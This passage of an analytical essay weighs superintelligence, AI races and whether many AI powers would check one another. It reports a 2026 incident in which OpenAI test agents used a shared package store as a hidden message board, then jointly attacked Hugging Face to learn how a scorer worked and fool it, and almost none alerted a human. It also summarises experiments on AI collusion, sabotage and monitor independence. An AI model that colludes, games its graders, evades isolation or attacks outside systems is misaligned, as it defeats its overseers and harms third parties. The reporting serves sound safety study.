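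Unlike horses, people can own stocks and land. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, someone whose share of it fell to a hundredth of what it is now would still be ten times richer. This argument holds only if people own something at the start and keep it. Governments protect property partly because they need the owners' work, taxes and votes, and that need might disappear.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues develop this concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that companies, governments and culture serve people fairly well because they depend on human participation. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and a state that taxes wages has reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. Once AI does the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and neglect its people, as some oil-funded governments do now. Those companies could use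 their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the process. This could happen without a coup, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Competition drives much of the delegation of decisions to AI. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that forbids delegation may fall behind its neighbours. Races between companies or between states also weaken safety work. Supporters of many powers can reply that people can hand over decisions without losing control of them for ever. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way of taking authority back. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations could keep staff who know how to do it, and a legislature could make every transfer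 of authority expire unless it votes to renew it.

Such rules cost money, so each competitor has a reason to drop them. Rival powers might therefore have to agree on minimum standards, and they would then face the coordination problems that led Bostrom to favour a singleton. But an agreement on reversible delegation may be easier to keep than a ban on superintelligence, because one country's violation would at first hurt mainly its own citizens, giving the others time to respond.

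Hendrycks generalized the argument about competition in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI development has all three, because companies try many designs and build new systems from the successful ones. If systems that hide their faults or resist being switched off make more money, their traits may spread even though no developer wants them. If 1% of systems had such traits and spread 10% faster than the rest in each generation of products, they would be the majority after 49 generations.

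But people can change what selection favours by changing the environment. In the same example, if inspectors removed 12% of the bad systems in every generation, those systems' relative growth would fall from 1.10 to about 0.97 and they would slowly die out. However, inspection also selects for systems that hide well, because those are the ones it misses. Hendrycks did not conclude that the world needs one ruler, and he later proposed, with Schmidt and Wang, a form of deterrence meant to keep several powers in existence.

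### When would rival systems expose each other?

Inspectors may need AI to help them understand other AI, so the case for many powers depends heavily on whether AI systems will report one another. A system can act as a check only if it detects misconduct, has a reason to report it, and can reach someone who is able to respond.

Having many AI monitors helps if they fail independently. If five monitors each have a 20% chance of missing a plot, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is only about 1 in 3,000. If the five are copies with the same blind spot, that chance could be close to 20%. We therefore learn little from the number of monitors until we know how different they are.

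An AI system that detects another's plot may not stop it if it would rather join. Suppose two equally matched AI systems could fight over resources worth 100, and fighting would destroy 20. Each would expect to get 40 from a fight, but they could agree to take 50 each. People who own some of those resources would have no say in the agreement. Bostrom's book considers such bargains and suggests that advanced AI might find treaties easier to enforce than people do. A world with many powers could then become a singleton by agreement.

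Copies might not have to bargain with one another. Bostrom discussed groups of identical digital minds that share a goal and care so little about their own survival that each will sacrifice itself for the group. He expected such groups to have an advantage over human organisations, which spend a lot of effort getting their members to cooperate.

Drexler was more optimistic. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that people can prevent collusion among very capable systems by giving them different training, information and tasks, limiting how they communicate, and rewarding them for finding one another's mistakes. Systems that wanted to conspire would then have to recruit others that gain by exposing them. His proposal assumes that developers can control communication, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.

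### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI has to break into a program through a particular flaw. It intended to keep the agents isolated. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and started using the store as a message board.

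METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

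The agents divided the work among themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of their work to further agents. Some took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes in a summary with the same title that agents recruited "sacrificial" members to end their runs early and send back information about the scorer. This is close to the behaviour Bostrom had predicted for groups of copies, though the sacrifices were small because many of the volunteers had little of their budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

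The agents almost entirely failed to check one another. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent saw that the activity was malicious and stayed away. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that a search of the records found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's work, says there is no evidence that any of them tried.

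*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes another such message board, on a public German wiki, where agents made about 17,000 edits in May and June 2026. Developers had meant those agents to read the internet without writing on it.

The incident is strong evidence that running copies in separate computing environments does not make them separate powers. It is much weaker evidence about how rival systems would behave. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Sol's involvement shows that different models can cooperate, but both came from the same company. The agents also had little reason to compete, since one agent's success took nothing from the others and nobody had offered a reward for reporting misconduct.

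Training may explain part of the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR could not investigate this. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with METR, and could remove private information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, so they could not test whether it would have behaved differently with unfamiliar agents.

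### Experiments with different models

Tan and colleagues built a game to study this kind of cooperation. Copies of a model take a four-question quiz, and each copy's notes contain only two of the answers. The copies can post on a shared wiki, but the rules forbid them to share answers or use anyone else's. The wiki has no search function or list of pages, so to find an answer, a copy has to guess the exact title another copy gave the page. This requires both copies to choose the same title independently. The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that copies find on another copy's page and use correctly.

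Across five models, the average rate rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. With more copies, it was more likely that at least one had posted under the right title. Some models also behaved differently in large groups. In groups of 64, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B posted an answer 38% of the time after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68% after reading one with 32 to 63. The copies seem to have been more willing to break the rule when they saw that many others had broken it.

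Mixing models reduced collusion. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, choose the same title 30% of the time, and two copies of Gemma do so 64% of the time. One copy of each does so only 5.4% of the time. In a group that is half Qwen and half Gemma, the chance that two randomly chosen copies pick the same title is therefore

¼ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.054 + ¼ × 0.64 ≈ 0.26,

compared with an average of 0.47 for the two models on their own. The collusion rate fell by less than this might suggest, and the benefit shrank as groups grew. Evenly mixed groups colluded less than the average of the two unmixed groups by 15 percentage points with four copies, 11 with eight and 6 with sixteen.

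The reason is that each model kept colluding with its own copies. When four copies of Qwen shared a wiki with four of Gemma, Qwen's rate was 39.8%, close to the 36.9% it reached in a group of four Qwen copies. Gemma's was 49.8%, compared with 52.0% in a group of its own. The two models failed to find each other's pages, and neither policed the other. A searchable wiki or an agreed way of naming pages could make those pages easier to find. The game also gave the models no conflict of interest, so it tests whether different models can find each other and is weak evidence about whether they would oppose each other.

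In other experiments, many models colluded when they had the chance. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared task and measured how much worse the group did when some members secretly pursued another aim. Most of the models they tested tended to collude if they had a private channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered competing agents secret tools for colluding. Although the agents were competing and the offers were neutrally worded, all four models in one set of results, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, accepted the tools in some trials.

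In markets, adding competitors usually makes collusion harder. Suppose *n* firms agree to share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, then gets nothing because they retaliate. Each firm gains by keeping the agreement only if it values next period's profit at least 1 − 1/*n* as much as this period's. This threshold is 50% for two firms and 90% for ten. In Tan and colleagues' game, by contrast, a larger group made collusion easier, because players lost nothing by helping and could not gain by betraying the group. Whether more AI systems would mean better checks may therefore depend on whether their interests conflict.

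Supervision curbs price collusion in some AI models more than in others. *Oversight is Not Compliance* reports an experiment in which pairs of AI agents repeatedly set prices. When a supervisor could veto prices, Claude Sonnet 4 returned to the competitive level. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded better to a request to revise its price, while GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high whatever the supervisor did. A regulator that applied one rule to every model might stop only some cartels.

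Agents from different companies can sometimes resist one another's deception. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes an informal contest in which each agent tried to sabotage a group project without the others noticing. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, both on their second attempt. This is mildly encouraging, but some agents failed for reasons unrelated to detection, as GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to. The successful agents had also learned from earlier attempts, so their rivals' vigilance might not stop sabotage for long.

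Training can greatly reduce collusion. *PROVE* (2026) compares ten released models in a long-running task and finds that they colluded in between 14% and 85% of episodes. Reinforcement learning on fewer than 200 interactions then cut the rate for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to 1% without making it worse at the task. The researchers trained and tested it in the same environment, so it might still collude elsewhere. The setting also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 82% of episodes in this comparison, but never in Tan and colleagues' game when the rules forbade sharing. Its rate rose to 55% when they removed that rule.

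These results favour precautions like Drexler's over simply having many systems. Monitors should come from different developers and have something to gain from reporting what they find. METR had no such monitor in its investigation. It relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. Another company's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to show its own models' private reasoning to a competitor's system. Companies are unlikely to do that regularly unless a government makes them.

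## The case against thinking in these terms at all

Supporters of a race to superintelligence, a ban on it or a world of many powers all plan around its arrival, which some critics think is a mistake. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They expect AI to transform the world as electricity did, with its main effects spread over decades and people still in control. Their view fits the replacement doctrine, but they add that preparing for superintelligence could itself make the world more dangerous.

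### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The large gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

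Serious mistakes slow adoption further. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their developers could not let them crash while learning.

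Counting users can also exaggerate how much has changed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

If this is right, an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory might leave most of the economy much the same for years. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large omission for debates about world order, because decisive strategic advantage depends mainly on armed force, and a government at war may accept risks that a hospital would not.

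### Does intelligence turn into power?

Arguments about superintelligence often place animals, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a good definition of this scale, let alone a way to measure it. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Knowledge and tools let people today alter the climate, which their distant ancestors could not do with much the same bodies and brains.

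The lack of a scale for intelligence is also a problem for the idea that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad attacks this idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Rendall and colleagues list among what may be the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion, though they take the possibility seriously. But supporters can restate the idea without a scale, for example by predicting that AI will do ten years of AI research in one year and leaving open how much more intelligent it will have become.

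According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl believes that collective superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, and that separating AI from people makes AI systems dangerous and unproductive. Existing societies do not meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, which must far outperform anything we have now. Still, Weyl is right that most human power comes from people working together.

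Narayanan and Kapoor similarly see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Their argument is least convincing for tasks where the people contribute nothing. They accept that chess is such a task, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. They also make two predictions whose failure could prove them wrong. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

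Even if both predictions hold, "people with AI" are not all on the same side. A government with millions of AI workers might overpower one with none, even if no machine outclassed its human users. The distinction between intelligence and power is therefore a better answer to the fear that AI will take over by itself than to the fear that some people will use it to rule others.

Many people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep systems from gaining that power, through audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that can be, though closing the gap that let OpenAI's agents communicate is the kind of ordinary security work they recommend.

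### Resilience or non-proliferation

Non-proliferation would confine powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, for instance by requiring licences or forbidding companies to release their models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would leave society more fragile. If many products relied on the same model, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. If someone stole the model or built an equivalent, the rest of society would be unprepared.

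Some critics of this framing prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. This includes finding weaknesses in software before attackers do, screening for dangerous biological materials, and protecting whistleblowers. Some of these policies make sense however AI develops, but others require choosing which future to prepare for.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If someone could build an uncontrollable superintelligence |
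|---|---|---|
| Early warning systems and whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Open models and more competition | Gives defenders better tools and prevents monopoly | Makes a dangerous system harder to contain |
| Licences and bans on open models | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | Leaves governments with fewer developers to watch |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing open models and competition cautiously, while being ready to change course. They do not base this on the probability of catastrophe, because they think nobody has good grounds for estimating it. But any choice of policy implies something about the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that open models prevent one unit of harm in a normal world and add 50 units if superintelligence proves uncontrollable. Releasing them is then worthwhile only if the chance of the second case is below 1 in 51, or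 about 2%. Whatever the real numbers are, a government that encourages open models is acting as if the danger were small or unlikely.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that non-proliferation would delay the spread of AI by a few months at most. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and they see no equivalent for AI. Advanced chips are at least a partial equivalent, which is why Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits them. But Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that controls would keep expanding as training became cheaper, and the draft treaty supports that warning because it restricts research as well as chips.

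Kapoor and Narayanan admit in the same essay that slow adoption does not protect people from misuse, because an attacker does not need to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Society would then depend on resilience, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. They say the US government is bad at these things. They hope it will improve, but if it does not, the extra months that non-proliferation might provide become more valuable.

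### The progress of 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that disappointment with a new model was a poor reason to agree with them, because their view concerns what happens after models improve. Even so, its emphasis has changed. Their original essay said that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that AI was advancing very rapidly in both software engineering and AI research, and that his own field was among the first that had to adapt.

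Narayanan still considers the framework correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. This is a large exception, since Aschenbrenner and others expect such a break. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously, but he denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to set the pace of change. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials still take years. They also think AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to check than at long, open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They plan to repeat the test, and one set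 of rejections is weak evidence about the next generation of models.

Forecasts that AI models would improve slowly have been inaccurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026 were also too slow, although many people had accused him of accepting company leaders' hype in his March 2025 article.

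However, Narayanan and Kapoor's main prediction is about adoption, and the economy can change slowly even while models improve quickly. The writer Derek Thompson disagrees with them about safety but agrees about adoption. They report that he relies on average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. These figures describe the economy so far and cannot show how more capable models will affect it.

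Individual forecasters provide evidence for both sides. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls a 2021 forecast by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo "frighteningly accurate". The roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions in 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. In his eighth annual review, he found that they had held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. Todd's comparison of whole groups is stronger evidence than either, because a few of many forecasters will be right by luck.

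This record greatly weakens the case for expecting AI research to slow down by itself, but the argument about institutions remains strong. Some people accept part of that argument even though they expect superintelligence soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

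### Whose interests the story serves

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a political objection in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He notes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it, and argues that the warnings help them. If only a few experts can save humanity from a godlike machine, those experts seem to deserve enormous investment and little democratic interference. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to what AI does now, such as setting the pace of work in Amazon warehouses and dismissing workers who fall behind.

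O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI. In November 2023 its board tried to remove Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit. At the least, the episode shows how little say the public has in who runs a leading AI company, a problem that becomes more serious as AI progress speeds up.

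Other scholars share some of his suspicion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace present debates to 1990s science fiction, especially Vinge's. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay distrusts the excitement about AGI and complains that its definitions are "all over the map". In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Carvalho argues that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic dangers. But Carvalho thinks AI's effects could be unlike those of earlier automation, and does not conclude that AI is normal.

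None of this shows that the warnings are false. A company that sells flood barriers profits from predictions of floods, but those predictions may still be accurate. People can also have motives for disbelieving the warnings. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the LessWrong forum, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

Some warnings also conflict with the speaker's apparent interests. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview reported in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down. He wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Better secrecy might help OpenAI against its competitors,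 but a pause would probably be expensive, so self-interest is a poor explanation for his advice.

O'Sullivan's claim about attention is harder to assess. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. He also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. Some of his proposals, including safety tests before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research, would please many people who fear superintelligence.

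His argument that human-level AI has always been a couple of decades away is weaker. That was a good reason for doubt while the predicted date kept getting later, but experts have recently been moving it closer.

### A race that talk could start

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that talk of an AI race between the United States and China may bring one about. He still calls it plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI will at some point let a leader make its advantage permanent. The danger is that governments act as if their rivals were already racing for that advantage.

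The earlier example of the Manhattan trap shows how words alone could have this effect. With its payoffs, each state should hold back only if it is at least 71% confident that the other will too. If speeches about winning lowered both states' confidence from 80% to 60%, both would switch from holding back to racing, although neither had changed its aims or its technology.

Race rhetoric also attracts money and researchers. O'Sullivan argues that as more of both go into the pursuit of AGI, other kinds of AI lose support, and the investment itself starts to make the prediction come true. He also thinks talk of permanent dominance makes restraint look unpatriotic. Such talk has not prevented all cooperation, since Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

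Treating AI competition as one race may also lead a country to pursue the wrong goal. RAND (2026) describes five races, including those to develop AGI, gain military power from AI and adopt AI across the economy. It adds that accidents and misuse could cancel out much of the benefit. A country might therefore build AGI first and still benefit less than a rival that used AI more widely and safely.

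Recent progress makes this criticism more important, because leaders have more to fear from a rival's AI when it works well. People who expect superintelligence can also accept the criticism. In a November 2026 debate, Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) reports that they agreed that the world needs a workable plan either way, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty.

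### Planning for something that does not exist

Kokotajlo and Erdil's agreement is a good answer to the complaint that superintelligence is too speculative to discuss. Governments prepare for pandemics caused by viruses nobody has seen yet, and a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years justifies some preparation. Delay would be risky if the necessary institutions took longer to build than the technology.

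Planning for superintelligence can make it seem inevitable. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, criticise the assumption that AI naturally leads towards automating all human work. They want more research on systems that help teams of people, and they think economic incentives and the culture of computer science favour automation too heavily. Governments that prepare for superintelligence can still influence what developers build, for example through the research they fund.

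The concept of a singleton is useful even to people who don't expect superintelligence. O'Sullivan objects to a small corporate elite making decisions for everyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators to one. Both positions concern how many independent powers remain. A government that gradually took control of which models people could release and what research they could publish would reduce that number, even if no machine ever outperformed its users.

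Planning also requires less precision than law enforcement. A government can prepare for much faster AI research, or find out whether its hospitals could keep running during a cyberattack, without the definition of superintelligence that Fearon demands. But if it wants to imprison people for building superintelligence, as Sanders and Casar propose, it has to define exactly what it is banning.

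## Would a lead in AI become control of the world?

The value of a lead in AI partly determines whether a country should race for superintelligence, help to ban it or prepare for a world of many powers. A lead becomes control of the world only if it lasts or grows, the leader can turn it into military or economic dominance, and rivals cannot respond in time. Simple mathematics can help us judge whether a lead would grow, but the other conditions depend more on things like submarines, chips and spies.

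### How a six-month lead could grow

Bostrom's 2014 book offers a formula for the speed of takeoff:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. People supply most of the effort at first. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system begins to supply most of it.

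Write *I* for the system's ability, and assume that it puts research effort into improving itself in proportion to *I*. If the difficulty stays constant, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and ability grows exponentially, doubling in a fixed time. But each improvement might make the next one easier, so that difficulty falls as 1/*I*. Dividing by 1/*I* is the same as multiplying by *I*, which gives

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*², with the solution *I* = 1/(*c*(*T* − *t*)).

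This curve is a hyperbola, and *T* is the date at which ability would become infinite. Ability doubles whenever the time left until *T* halves. Bostrom works through a similar case in which people keep helping and ability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover ability has risen a thousandfold.

Two projects might follow the same curve, with the follower a time *L* behind the leader. If ability doubles every year and *L* is six months, the leader is always 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower. On the hyperbola, the follower's ability is 1/(*c*(*T* + *L* − *t*)), so the leader is 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*) times as capable.

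| Time left before the leader's blow-up date | Leader's advantage with annual doubling | Leader's advantage with hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| One month | 1.41 times | 7 times |
| One week | 1.41 times | About 27 times |

The follower is six months behind throughout, on either curve. No real system becomes infinitely capable, so growth has to stop before *T*. If both projects face the same ceiling and the leader reaches it a week before *T*, the follower keeps improving after the leader has stopped. The leader's advantage falls from 27 times to 14 times after 13 weeks, and disappears after 26. The leader therefore has at most six months to make its position permanent by other means. With a lower ceiling, reached a month before *T*, the leader would never be more than seven times as capable as its rival.

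In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) lists several possible ceilings on the growth of AI capabilities, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. Growth might therefore stop far below perfect reasoning. Ord also questions whether all intelligence explosions would end at the same level. If the leader kept a better kind of algorithm secret, the follower could reach its own ceiling and still be far behind.

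### Each round of improvement takes time

In the equations above, every gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so ability cannot become infinite by then, however large the improvements are.

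In the step-by-step version of *cI*², each round adds the square of the present ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. Ability always stays finite, but a project one round ahead would still increase its lead, from 2 times as capable as its rival to 3, then 7 and then 43 times.

Growth can become infinite by a finite date only if each round of improvement is shorter than the last and the rounds shrink quickly enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems doing research that doubled the speed of computers, which would make the systems themselves twice as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. If the doublings instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length would have no limit, so there would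 be no date by which growth became infinite.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would start at its present exponential rate, speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate and finally level off.

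During the fast exponential stage, a developer with a lead of *L* is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival, where *D* is the time capability takes to double. A six-month lead would make it 64 times as capable if capability doubled every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubled every fortnight. A lead can therefore become a very large advantage even without hyperbolic growth.

Who holds the lead may depend on which feedback loop drives AI progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguish feedback through better AI software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. An intelligence explosion in software alone could happen inside one company, using chips it already owned. If progress also required better chips, the leader would need chip designers and makers of chipmaking equipment, who are spread over several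 countries. An explosion that depended on building more factories and power stations would favour countries with a large industrial base, so China might do better in that contest than in a race over software.

### Do further gains get too hard?

Thorstad's main objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* concern recalcitrance. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that keeping up this doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

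An economic model that Ord discusses shows when this would prevent an explosion. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI systems that do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The rate of improvement is then proportional to

*A*^(1 + λ − β).

The number λ measures how much extra researchers help. It equals 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the pace of research, and is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

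The figures for Moore's law support Thorstad's premise that ideas get harder to find, but not his conclusion if AI can supply the researchers. Chips that double in performance every two years improve about three-millionfold in 43 years, roughly the period of the estimate. An 18-fold increase in researchers was enough to sustain this, which implies that β was only about a fifth of λ. If research effort had risen in proportion to chip performance, progress would have accelerated sharply.

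Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If AI made nine-tenths of a research project instantaneous and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole project would go only ten times as fast. Experiments that need a large training run or a new factory could be that remaining tenth. Better AI might find ways around some of these bottlenecks, but the model with λ and β leaves them out, because researchers are its only input to progress.

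Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess. Ord rightly replies that chess ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning, so the same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. The reply removes one reason to expect slow growth, but it also weakens any claim that AI is already growing explosively on some chosen measure.

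A short run of data could not settle the question. If some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth would be faster than exponential, but it could continue in that pattern without ever reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord wants AI companies to report their generation times. The best evidence that leads will grow would be complete rounds of model development that keep getting shorter while still bringing gains as large as before. If rounds stop getting shorter at several months and the gains shrink despite much more AI research effort, Thorstad will look right.

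### Past technology races

Bostrom compared how long the second superpower took to match the first in six technologies that both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First superpower to have it | Months until the other had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
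| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

The median gap of 20 months is much longer than a takeoff lasting days or weeks, so the first project could finish such a takeoff before the second began. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the result depends on when progress speeds up. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A rival six months behind is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes.

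Six cases from one rivalry are a small sample, and secrets have lasted far longer in other periods. China, for example, kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years. A clear lead in a major weapon did not bring control of the world in any of the six cases in the table, but none of these technologies helped to invent its own successor the way AI might.

In Katja Grace's online discussion of the book, Christiano said that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase, and the budgets of today's largest AI developers are much closer to that figure than to $1 billion.

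Kokotajlo once argued that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a fast takeoff. He guessed that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology had been enough to dominate the world. If AI sped up technological progress by a factor of 10 to 100, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If one project has three years' worth of secret ideas and everyone then starts to innovate ten times as fast, rivals can rediscover those ideas in about four months. He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds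 apart. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, that is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in time becomes much smaller.

The correction makes secrecy and concentration central. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for that figure. A commenter on his review added that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does, which would make ideas easier to hoard than they were in the Industrial Revolution.

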